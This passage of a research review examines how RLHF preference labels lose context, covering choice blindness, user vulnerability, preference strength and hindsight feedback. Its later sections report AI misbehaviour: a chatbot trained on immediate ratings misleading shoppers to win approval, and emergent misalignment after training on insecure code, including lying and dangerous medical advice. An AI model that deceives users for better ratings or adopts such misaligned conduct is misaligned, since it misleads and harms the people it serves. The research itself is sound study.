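The workers in this study wrote questions rather than choosing between responses, so the size of the effect may not carry over to preference labels, but similar copying is plausible. Anthropic's advanced instructions included sample responses with comments, and one comment praised a correct answer for suggesting professional help if serious problems arose. A worker could learn to check whether advice is suitably cautious, or could just learn to pick whichever answer mentions a professional. Both approaches would produce the same labels until a bad answer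 mentioned a professional.

### Preferences that people construct during the task

When a rater already has a view, the instructions determine which part of it the label records. But Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), drawing on decades of survey research, argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that sometimes people have no settled view until someone asks. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Later experiments found that people choose differently when a treatment is described as having a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% mortality rate.

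Ghafouri and colleagues divide raters' responses into four types:

| Type | What happened | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater had no preference but had to answer | Exclude the response or reduce its weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater formed a view on the spot from whatever seemed important | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misunderstood or misperformed the task | Fix the task or screen raters |
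| Genuine preference | The rater had a real view, though perhaps not a firm one | Use it for training |

One proposed way to tell the types apart is to check whether a rater gives similar answers at different times, under equivalent wordings, with the options in a different order, and on different items about the same value. None of these checks can detect a rater who consistently uses an unusual definition of "helpful".

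They applied two of the checks to existing data. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot responses, they found 44 cases in which someone had scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive.

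These counts don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected only inconsistent cases. They also classified the cases by content, so an inconsistent score for a bland greeting almost automatically counted as a non-attitude. The scores could instead reflect a stable preference and a missing record of what else was on the screen, if the rater saw the greeting beside better responses on one occasion and worse ones on another.

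The other check used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron and suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute this to the wording. The rater may also have known too little about reactors to recognise that the requests were equally dangerous, in which case the missing context is the rater's level of expertise.

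### Filtering out inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined how raters' inconsistency affects the overall verdict in PluriHarms. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

This is strong evidence that a developer's choice of which raters to filter can change the labels, but it doesn't show that the filtered labels are better. A rater who scores every worrying prompt at 100 will look perfectly consistent, while one who uses the whole scale has more room to vary, so the filter may favour severe raters as well as careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

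Inattention doesn't fully explain raters' inconsistency, because people who passed attention checks were also inconsistent. Raters' demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in consistency. A developer therefore couldn't use these traits to identify inconsistent raters and would have to ask some questions twice.

### Choice blindness

If people often form their preferences during a task, they might not notice when someone changes their answer. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with 50 online participants, who each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public dataset. After some choices, participants had to explain their decision on a page that showed only the response they had picked. In four of each person's trials, the page instead showed the rejected response under the heading "You selected this response as the better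 one."

In 91% of the 200 trials, participants did not point out that the page had swapped the answer they chose for the other one, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. When the page showed the other answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

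Wu's result is weaker evidence against the original choices. The swap happened after participants had chosen, so someone could have chosen for a good reason and then forgotten which response they picked. The page didn't show the two responses together, and a swap counted as detected only if the participant explicitly objected in the written explanation. Some people noticed without objecting, since 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. The experiment is more worrying for developers who hope to recover lost context by asking raters to explain their choices afterwards, because an explanation may describe whichever response is on the screen instead of the reason for the original choice.

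Prompts can sway AI raters too. Wu also asked language models to choose between two responses, then argued that the other response was much better and asked them to reconsider. Across 13 models, the median model switched its choice 91.4% of the time.

### How swapped labels affect a reward model

In a separate experiment, Wu randomly reversed some of the labels in Anthropic's dataset and trained reward models on the result. For a small model, the average score gap between preferred and rejected responses halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong, and for a larger model it halved at 32.6%. Accuracy on correctly labelled test pairs barely changed at first, falling by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were wrong.

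The Bradley-Terry model explains why. If a response wins a fraction $p$ of comparisons and someone reverses a random fraction $s$ of the labels, its new win rate is

$$p' = (1-s)\,p + s\,(1-p)$$

A response that wins 90% of comparisons leads by $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.20$ points. Randomly reversing one label in six lowers its win rate to 77% and almost halves its lead, to 1.19 points. The reward model still ranks that response higher, so the model's accuracy on the pair doesn't change. Random reversals make the better response lose on average only if they affect more than half of the labels.

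When instructions change, labels are most likely to change where the responses are close, and they may all change in the same direction, so the changes aren't random. Wu tested a severe version of this by reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps. The small model then changed its preferred response in 40% of test pairs, compared with about 20% when the same number of labels was reversed at random. In either case, the 91% from the human experiment can't be used to estimate $s$, because failing to notice a swap doesn't mean the original label was wrong.

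### Lost context or no preference?

Suppose one rater picks the confident lisinopril answer 90% of the time when asked for the more direct answer, and 10% of the time when asked for the safer one. A second rater has no preference and picks it half the time under either instruction. If each instruction accounts for half of the labels and nobody records which instruction went with which label, both raters choose the confident answer 50% of the time, and a reward model trained on these labels gives the two answers equal scores.

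Recording the instruction would separate the two cases. For the first rater, a reward model given the instruction could learn to score the confident answer 2.20 points higher under one instruction and 2.20 points lower under the other. For the second, the difference would remain zero under both instructions because that rater has no preference.

To tell these cases apart, researchers need to repeat some comparisons under the same instruction and others under a different one. A rater whose choices are consistent under each instruction but differ between them has a preference that depends on context. If the choices vary under the same instruction, the rater may have no preference, or may be responding to something unrecorded, such as the other answers on the screen. Neither Ghafouri and colleagues nor Wu varied the raters' instructions in this way. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues called for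 research on how different instructions affect labels and model behaviour, and in 2026 Coyne was still asking how far instructions affect raters' judgements.

The remedy for raters without a preference is to let them say so. Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey results can change dramatically when people have an "I don't know" option. OpenAI encouraged labelers to mark similar outputs as tied and dropped the ties before training. Anthropic told workers to use the middle of the scale when two responses were equally good or bad, and discarded comparisons with the weakest preferences. Both policies remove some forced choices, but a tie can mean that the rater found two answers equally good or couldn't judge them. A separate "can't judge" button would let raters indicate which they meant.

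## Who was the answer for, and what was at stake?

Even an expert rater with plenty of time and clear instructions often doesn't know who asked the question. Take the prompt "How much paracetamol can a three-year-old have?" Of two responses, one gives the dose in milligrams per kilogram and the shortest safe gap between doses. The other explains how to find the dose on the bottle, warns against combining medicines that contain paracetamol, and lists the symptoms that need a doctor's attention. A nurse would probably want the first and a worried parent the second. The prompt doesn't identify the reader, so the rater has to imagine one, and the label doesn't record which reader the rater imagined.

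### Sen's basic and non-basic judgements

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) apply the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between basic and non-basic judgements to preference labels. A judgement is basic if the person means it to apply in all conceivable circumstances, and non-basic if some circumstance would change it. Pitis and colleagues argue that many preference labels, perhaps most, are non-basic. For example, the better answer to a technical question may depend on the user's education, and the better answer to a question about etiquette on where the user lives.

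The distinction goes back to Sen (1967), in *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgments*. Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, quotes Sen's example of someone who believes that a rise in national income means a better economic situation. We can ask whether this person would still think so if the poor had become poorer and the rich much richer. If not, the judgement is non-basic. We can test a rater who picked the parent's answer about paracetamol the same way, by asking whether they would still pick it for a nurse.

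Sen pointed out that a single reversal in this test shows that a judgement is non-basic, but the test can never prove that a judgement is basic, because nobody can consider every possible circumstance. A developer therefore can't establish by questioning raters that a label holds for every user.

A non-basic judgement often rests on a more general one. Someone may oppose printing money only because they oppose inflation. Similarly, two raters may both want the answer that the reader can use most safely, but give opposite labels because one pictures the reader as a nurse and the other as a parent.

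Pitis and colleagues describe an ideal rater as one who averages over the people who might have asked. Let $\Delta_z$ be how much better the first response is than the second for a user of type $z$, and let $p(z \mid x)$ be the probability that this type of user wrote prompt $x$. The ideal rater's preference is then

$$\Delta(x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\,\Delta_z$$

Suppose the parent's answer is three units better for parents and two units worse for nurses. A rater who thinks 80% of the people asking are parents will prefer it by an average of $0.8 \times 3 - 0.2 \times 2 = 2$ units. In a hospital reference tool where only 10% are parents, the same answer is worse by an average of 1.5 units, so the rater's label would be wrong for that tool.

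### Telling judges who the user is

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, tested what happens when judges receive the missing information. They started with 3,580 prompts from five chatbot evaluation datasets. GPT-4o classified 76% of them as open-ended and 18% as missing essential information, with some prompts in both groups. Three language models agreed that 1,881 of the prompts needed more context.

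The models then wrote follow-up questions with sets of possible answers. One question for "Is coffee good for you?" was whether the user had hypertension. Each prompt had about nine questions, and GPT-4o picked a consistent set of answers to represent one imaginary user. Human reviewers found about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic.

Malaviya and colleagues compared three pairs of chatbots in three settings, with the context given to nobody, only to the judges, or to both the judges and the chatbots. For each pair and setting, three people judged the responses to each of 100 prompts, and five AI judges assessed the full set. Each cell below gives the two chatbots' win rates in percent, with ties making up the rest.

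| Chatbots | Judges | No context | Judges only | Chatbots and judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | AI | 39–53 | 54–46 | 68–32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | People | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | AI | 47–47 | 45–55 | 75–24 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |
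| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | AI | 55–39 | 47–53 | 64–36 |

The rankings changed most when the chatbots also received the context, but that changed the responses being judged. The "judges only" column is a better guide to what a label loses, because the chatbots still answered without context. There, the AI judges reversed two leads and broke a near-tie, while people kept the same winner in all three pairs. But win rates can hide changes that cancel out, as they did when experts replaced crowdworkers in MultiPref.

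Context also made judges agree more. On average, between 66% and 71% of the human judges sided with the majority when they had no context, compared with 71% to 75% when only the judges had it. The AI judges' agreement rose by 8 to 11 percentage points. The human gains are less certain, since only one of the six comparisons with the no-context setting was statistically significant, and in that one the chatbots had the context too. Chance agreement is also high on this measure, since three people who flipped coins to choose between two responses would score 75% on average, or somewhat less if they could also call a tie.

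Part of the gain in agreement may come from the procedure. Human judges with context first checked each response against every follow-up answer, and a shared checklist could increase agreement even if it didn't describe any particular person. But the judges' written reasons suggest that they also paid attention to different things when they had context, since they mentioned style and other surface qualities less often.

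### Which users the default answers suit

If raters imagine a certain kind of user, training should favour answers that suit that user. Malaviya and colleagues looked for this pattern by asking Gemini 1.5 Pro to rate how relevant GPT-4o's ordinary answers would be to different people. Gemini rated the answers as more relevant to people with a basic understanding of the subject than to experts. It also rated them as more relevant to Western users, people on middle to high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults than to others.

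Human ratings of 25 prompts per attribute correlated with Gemini's ratings at 0.65 for age and 0.53 for culture, but only 0.28 for income, so the income result is the weakest. The study also can't show where the pattern came from. It could have come from raters who pictured someone like themselves, or from the text GPT-4o learned from before anyone rated its answers.

A user's circumstances affect both how relevant an answer is and how much harm it could do. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested how GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered health and finance questions. People with professional experience in these fields wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. OpenAI's o3 model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, both for a generic user and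 for the people in the profiles.

The same answers scored about 5 ("safe") for the generic user and about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users. They scored 5 to 6 for users with low vulnerability, so the generic rating was slightly too low for them. When the researchers added up to five personal facts to the prompt, the models' new answers scored almost 4 for highly vulnerable users, still about a point below the score o3 gave without seeing the profile. No human experts checked these ratings, and a judge model given details of someone's debts and illness may rate any answer lower, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

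### Strength, severity and reversibility

A binary label gives a trivial preference the same weight as a vital one. At least three different things are missing from it:

- **Strength of preference** is how much more the rater likes one response than the other.
- **Severity** is how much harm would follow if the user acted on the worse response.
- **Reversibility** is whether the user could notice the mistake and undo it.

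How strongly a rater prefers one answer doesn't always match how much harm a bad answer could do. A rater may strongly dislike a birthday message full of exclamation marks, though sending it would harm nobody. The same rater may only slightly prefer one of two answers about a drug, because they look nearly identical and the rater hasn't noticed a misplaced decimal point in one. A wrong formula in a household budget can be expensive, but the user can correct it, whereas an overdose may do permanent damage.

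Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, show why a developer needs to know more than which response was preferred. In their example, model A corrects a dangerous medical error, worth 100 units, while model B improves the writing on two other prompts, worth 0.2 units each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, although model A is far more valuable.

Their proof uses two models that differ on two prompts, with each model better on one. Two developers could agree on the better response to each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their binary labels would be identical, so any method that uses only these labels would misjudge which model at least one of them prefers. Siththaranjan and colleagues' impossibility proof has a similar structure but depends on differences between raters, whereas this problem arises even for a single developer whose preferences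 are perfectly consistent.

Training involves trade-offs between prompts, so the developer needs to know which prompts matter more. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run and found that 27% ended with a higher loss than at the start, although the average loss fell.

Repeated votes don't show how much was at stake either, because nearly everyone would pick the better response whether the worse one contained an obvious spelling mistake or dangerous medical advice.

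### Measures of how much a preference matters

Researchers have tried several ways to record more than a binary choice. The table compares what they capture.

| Measure | Strength | Severity | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen or rejected | No | No | No |
| Graded preference, such as "much better" | In coarse steps | Only if the rater considers it | Only if the rater considers it |
| Which of two preferences is stronger | As an order | Only if the rater considers it | Only if the rater considers it |
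| Stated willingness to pay | As an amount | Only if the rater considers it | Only if the rater considers it |
| Severity level of a harmful response | No | In coarse steps | Depends on how the developer defines the levels |

Some methods estimate preference strength without asking raters for it. Response times are one indirect sign. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) calculates strength from the data and uses it to set a margin like the one in Llama 2's training. Chittepu and Singhal (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, set margins by asking which of two preferences is stronger, and the resulting models wrote better responses than models trained with other margin methods. These comparisons came from existing scores or a language model, so the experiment doesn't show how well people can make them.

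Whitfill and Slocum asked people directly. Five labelers stated how much they would pay to replace one response with another, for more than 25,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's public data. The labelers reported that this took about 6% to 10% longer than an ordinary comparison. If $w$ is the amount a labeler would pay to move from response $y$ to response $y'$, the reward model learns by minimising the average of

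$$\big(r(x,y') - r(x,y) - w\big)^2$$

An improvement worth five units should therefore produce a score difference 50 times as large as an improvement worth 0.1 units would. Whitfill and Slocum applied the same idea to DPO and compared the result with ordinary DPO. The table shows the share of held-out pairs on which each model produced the preferred response.

| Pairs | Ordinary DPO | DPO with payments |
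|---|---|---|
| All, equally weighted | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| All, weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Substantive differences only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Style differences only | 66.7% | 55.6% |

The payments shifted the model's successes from style to substance, as the theory predicts, but didn't make it right much more often. Most of the percentages are close to 50%, so the evidence for the theory is modest.

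Willingness to pay is also closer to a measure of how strongly a labeler prefers a response than of how much harm a bad one would do. One labeler offered 6.34 units, a high payment, to replace a response that contained only a spreadsheet error message with a proper answer about data structures. The error message was useless but harmless. The method also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to everyone, which is doubtful in cases like the college-aid example, where the students who need the grant most can least afford to pay for information about it. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's payments by their standard deviation to make them comparable across labelers. If one labeler received mostly medical questions and another mostly birthday messages, this step would remove some of the real difference in stakes between their batches.

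*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) is a preference dataset whose labels grade harm from minor to severe and sort it into 19 categories. A moderation model trained on these labels judged the severity of unsafe exchanges with 85% accuracy. But Kempermann and colleagues' results suggest that severity also depends on the reader, so a severity label may depend on which user the labeler imagined.

A developer who knows how serious each kind of mistake is can use that information during training, by giving serious mistakes more weight, or afterwards, by training without the weights and then adjusting the model's predictions. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) describes a test that compares the two approaches. If the adjusted predictions do better by the human's own measure of how serious each mistake is, then weighting the training did more harm than good.

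### What raters expect the agent to do next

Raters usually judge a response before anyone knows its consequences, so they have to predict them. When the response is an action, such as a manoeuvre by a self-driving car, this includes predicting how well the system in training will carry it out. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two routes to the same destination, a quicker one along a cliff edge and a longer, safe one. A rater who expects the trained car to drive perfectly should prefer the cliff road, but that preference could send the car over the edge if it turns out to drive clumsily.

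In their model, the probability of preferring the first of two clips is

$$P(\text{first} \succ \text{second}) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(A_1 - A_2)\big)$$

where $A_1$ and $A_2$ measure how good the actions in each clip are, given how the rater expects the agent to behave afterwards, and $\alpha$ sets how consistently the rater chooses. Suppose a safe action earns nothing, while a risky one leads to a gain or a loss of one unit. A rater who expects the agent to lose 10% of the time values the risk at $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ and prefers it. If the trained agent actually loses 70% of the time, the risk is worth $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$, and the safe action was better.

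Dandekar and colleagues tested the effect of a rater's wrong beliefs about an agent, using a simulated rater and a simulated grid with a goal and two cliff squares. They varied how often the agent moved at random and how often the rater expected it to. When the agent never moved at random, the average return was 7.92 if the rater believed this and 3.47 if the rater expected random moves half the time. The correct belief produced the highest return at three of the four rates of random movement. The exception was 10%, where a rater who expected no random moves produced a higher return.

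They then tested whether beliefs change people's preferences. Before the task, some participants watched a video of a simulated car driving well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third group watched neither. All participants compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, with one clip faster and the other more cautious. People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than people who had seen good driving ($p = 0.015$).

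The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis covered 46 people per group, out of 259 participants, and used only the answers they were extremely confident about. Still, the two groups judged the same clips and differed only in what they had seen beforehand, and an ordinary label wouldn't record that difference.

Something similar could happen with chatbots, though this experiment didn't test them. A rater who believes that a model sounds confident only when it is right might reward a confident answer about lisinopril. Training would then make the model more likely to sound confident, even though it may be unable to detect its own errors.

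### Feedback before and after the outcome

In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked what would change if the feedback came after the outcome. In their main test, a chatbot advises a customer choosing between three products. The chatbot has the full list of features, while the customer must ask about them. A typical customer wants a television with 8K resolution, which some of the televisions don't have.

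With ordinary feedback, the customer rates the conversation before finding out what the product is like. Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1. If the chatbot's claims raise the customer's confidence that the television is suitable from 50% to 90%, the purchase's expected value seems to rise from 0 to 0.8, and the chatbot gets a better rating for the same television.

RLHS uses a language model to simulate what happens after the purchase, and collects the rating only then. The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't improve its rating by raising false hopes. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulation is sometimes wrong. The language model Llama 3.1 70B played the customer during training and supplied the ratings. With immediate feedback, the customer's satisfaction rose during training while the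 actual value of the purchases fell below zero, whereas both rose with simulated outcomes.

The researchers then had 200 people use a chatbot based on Llama 3 8B, which they had trained with one kind of feedback or the other. Participants decided whether to buy, then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it. Scores ranged from −1 for a purchase that failed the requirements to 1 for one that met them at the lowest available price. Buying nothing scored 0.

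| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants rated the two chatbots almost equally before the outcome, so a dataset of immediate ratings would hardly have distinguished them. This is strong evidence that the timing of feedback matters in this setting.

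However, the setting was unusually easy to simulate. A product either had the required feature or didn't, and the answer was available at once. By contrast, the effects of a drug may take weeks to appear and depend on facts about the patient that a simulation doesn't have. Buyers could also reverse a mistake by returning the product.

### Would an affected user choose the same answer?

None of these experiments compared a paid rater's choices with those of someone who had to live with the result, so any conclusion about how they differ is an inference. The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study were following assigned requirements and didn't take the product home. Whitfill and Slocum's labelers never paid the amounts they named, and people's answers about hypothetical payments can differ from what they do with their own money.

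Raters don't live with the consequences of an answer, which could make them either too trusting or too cautious. A rater who will never take the tablet may be too ready to accept a confident answer about the dose. A rater whose employer penalises unsafe choices may prefer the response that only recommends seeing a doctor, even though a parent with a feverish child at night needs to know what to do until morning.

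Collecting feedback from real users would solve only part of the problem. They have something at stake, but when they click the thumbs-up button, they usually don't know how things will turn out. To separate the effect of having a stake from the effect of knowing the outcome, researchers could ask users and paid raters to judge the same answers twice, once immediately and again after the outcome is known. If both groups had the same information about the user, a gap between their first judgments would show the effect of having a stake. The change between the first and second judgments would show the effect of knowing the outcome.

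## Does missing context make trained models generalise worse?

A reward model that never receives the context can still do well with people like those in its training data, because it learns what suits most of them. It is more likely to do badly when the mix of contexts changes, for example when a hospital uses a model trained on the general public's preferences.

### What a clean test would need

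In the paracetamol example, suppose parents choose the answer with the warnings 90% of the time, nurses choose it 20% of the time, and parents supply 80% of the training labels. Without the context, a reward model can do no better than favour the answer with the warnings every time. With the context, it can favour that answer for parents and the one with the exact dose for nurses. The table shows how many choices each model would predict correctly.

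| Reward model | Training mix (80% parents) | Hospital mix (10% parents) |
|---|---|---|
| Context withheld | 76% | 27% |
| Context given | 88% | 81% |

Withholding the context lowers performance by 12 percentage points on the training mix and by 54 in the hospital. A test on held-out data from the training mix would therefore miss most of the drop in the hospital.

A clean test would train two reward models on identical judgements, give the context to only one, and test both on data with a different mix of contexts. The prompts must not give away the context, but in Anthropic's original helpfulness and harmlessness data they often did. A third model should receive irrelevant text in place of the context, because extra text can change what a model learns regardless of its content. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that even an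 arbitrary fixed prompt during training can stop a learned trait from appearing when the prompt is absent. Researchers would then need to train a language model with each reward model and compare the language models' behaviour.

Researchers have apparently run only parts of this test. The experiment that merged helpfulness and harmlessness feedback withheld the rater's criterion and tested the resulting model on jailbreaks, but it had no comparison model that received the criterion.

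### When the criterion no longer matches the prompt

In the closest study, *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) varied how well the prompt predicted the rater's criterion. They used Siththaranjan and colleagues' relabelled version of Anthropic's data. They call a pair consistent if the criterion fits the type of prompt, such as harmlessness for a prompt meant to provoke harm. They built six training sets of 30,000 comparisons, in which 50% to 100% of pairs were consistent, and tested the models on consistent and inconsistent pairs separately.

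Every model received the criterion as an input. The simplest one added it to a numerical summary of the prompt and response. The most elaborate, called adversarial, had a separate output for each criterion and a second network that predicted the criterion from the model's internal summary of the text. The model was trained to make these predictions fail, so that its scores would depend less on the type of prompt.

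| Consistent pairs in training | Simple model: consistent test | Simple model: inconsistent test | Adversarial model: consistent test | Adversarial model: inconsistent test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 60.0% | 66.3% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 63.7% | 56.7% | 67.9% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 68.4% | 53.5% |

As training data became more consistent, both models got better at predicting familiar combinations and worse at unfamiliar ones. With 100% consistent data, neither did much better than guessing on inconsistent pairs, although both were given the criterion that applied. Their training data contained no judgments of how helpful a response to a provocation was, so they had little basis for predicting one. Recording the context is therefore not enough if each context occurs with only one kind of prompt.

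When users write their own prompts, their preferences could easily be correlated with the topics they ask about. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts who ask about niche topics and also prefer answers full of jargon. The data would then contain few judgements from laypeople on specialist answers, even if it recorded every user's profession.

The researchers changed only the composition of the training data, so this is strong evidence that composition affects generalisation. But part of the drop may be due to a change of labeller. People labelled the consistent pairs and GPT-3.5 labelled the inconsistent ones, so the models in the bottom row learned only from people's judgements and then had to predict GPT-3.5's. Every model was given the criterion, so the experiment can't show how much harm withholding it would do.

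Some of the failure may occur because two qualities usually appear together in the training data, rather than because the labels omit raters' circumstances. In a second experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar computed labels from two scores for each response, weighting truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters, with no rater or hidden criterion involved. They varied the correlation between the scores in training, then tested the reward models on pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. Accuracy fell from 64.5% when the training scores were uncorrelated to 57.8% when their correlation was 0.9. On pairs like those in training, it fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%.

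### Confident scores for contested pairs

If raters disagree because their circumstances or tastes differ, a reward model should ideally give the two responses similar scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens in *Diverging Preferences*. They obtained the individual votes behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, a dataset where three to five people rated each response from 1 to 5. They counted a pair as contested if raters disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs where everyone's preference was slight or a tie. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested.

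The researchers then read samples of the contested pairs to find out why people had disagreed. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, ambiguous prompts in 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses in only 14% and 24%. In 10% of each sample, the disagreement involved how much expertise an answer assumed, as with the parent and the nurse. The researchers inferred these causes from the text and didn't ask the raters, but the pattern suggests that much of the disagreement wasn't due to carelessness.

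The reward models' scores barely reflected strong disagreement among raters. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined ratings, scored two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when the raters agreed on a winner. The average gap was 1.34 points when some raters strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, and 0.86 points when most raters called a tie.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model could pick out the contested pairs. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random contested pair as more contested than a random agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5. For an ordinary reward model, they treated a smaller gap between a pair's two scores as a sign of disagreement.

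| Reward model | MultiPref: AUROC | MultiPref: choices predicted | HelpSteer2: AUROC | HelpSteer2: choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 66.3% | 0.482 | 68.3% |
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | 0.438 | 64.8% | 0.489 | 67.8% |
| Mean and variance, earlier method | 0.549 | 53.3% | 0.573 | 57.4% |
| Mean and variance, new method | 0.615 | 66.4% | 0.582 | 68.4% |

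The ordinary models did slightly worse than guessing, even when trained on every vote. In theory, a Bradley-Terry model with enough votes on a pair would give evenly matched responses equal scores, but the test pairs were new, so the model had to apply what it had learned from other pairs. It may have learned to give detailed answers higher scores because people usually like them, and then scored the longer response higher by just as much where raters were split.

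The new version of Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional approach to learning about disagreement also uses ties and how strongly raters preferred a response. It was better at finding contested pairs, but it predicted raters' choices, a standard measure of quality, no more accurately than an ordinary reward model trained on majority labels.

The study is good evidence that ordinary reward models hide disagreement. But the test pairs came from the same datasets as the training pairs, so the study doesn't measure what happens when the mix of raters or users changes. The researchers also didn't train language models on the scores.

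They did find a related problem in AI judges, which picked a winner about as often when MultiPref's annotators disagreed (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). For ambiguous prompts, a judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to responses that asked for clarification. A chatbot might therefore lose points for trying to recover the missing context by asking whether the person wanting a paracetamol dose was a parent or a nurse.

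### Insecure code for a class

The best evidence that context can change generalisation comes from experiments on training data other than human feedback. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code, without telling the user about the flaws. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a control for this experiment in which the model learned from the same insecure code, but the users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. This model didn't become broadly misaligned.

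Betley and colleagues suggested that the request gives the assistant an innocent reason for writing insecure code. The comparison supports a causal conclusion because the answers were identical and only the requests differed. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) replicated the main effect on GPT-4o, where training on insecure code raised misaligned behaviour by 13.4 percentage points on a general benchmark and 23.1 points on a test of deception. Results for open models were less consistent, and in some the effect appeared in only one of two training runs.

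However, the class request didn't remove the problem completely. Dubiński and colleagues trained seven copies of GPT-4.1 on the educational data and found almost no misalignment on ordinary questions. When they reworded the same questions as requests for class materials, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Copies trained on secure code had almost no misalignment with either wording, so the wording alone wasn't responsible. For GPT-4o, the rate on the reworded questions was only 0.3%. At least in GPT-4.1, the context had partly confined the misbehaviour to situations that resembled the training data.

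Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, produced a similar effect by adding a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters. If the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English when the instruction was absent, but still often used capitals. Training with a prompt describing a malicious assistant likewise reduced the broad misbehaviour caused by the insecure code.

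They suggest that an explanation makes the answers less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. In a simplified calculation, if a model gives an answer a probability $p$, the loss is $-\log p$ and the push towards that answer is proportional to $1-p$. If an explanation raises $p$ from 1% to 60%, the loss falls from 4.61 to 0.51 and the initial push falls from 0.99 to 0.40.

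The prompt's meaning seems to matter, as well as the fixed-text effect that Riché and Warncke found. Tan and colleagues found that a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention the flaws in the code didn't prevent the broad misbehaviour. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, prompts that strongly described the unwanted trait cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and trait-describing prompts worked better than placebos. But an explanation doesn't always teach the right alternative. According to *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, models trained this way rarely went on to correct users' false claims.

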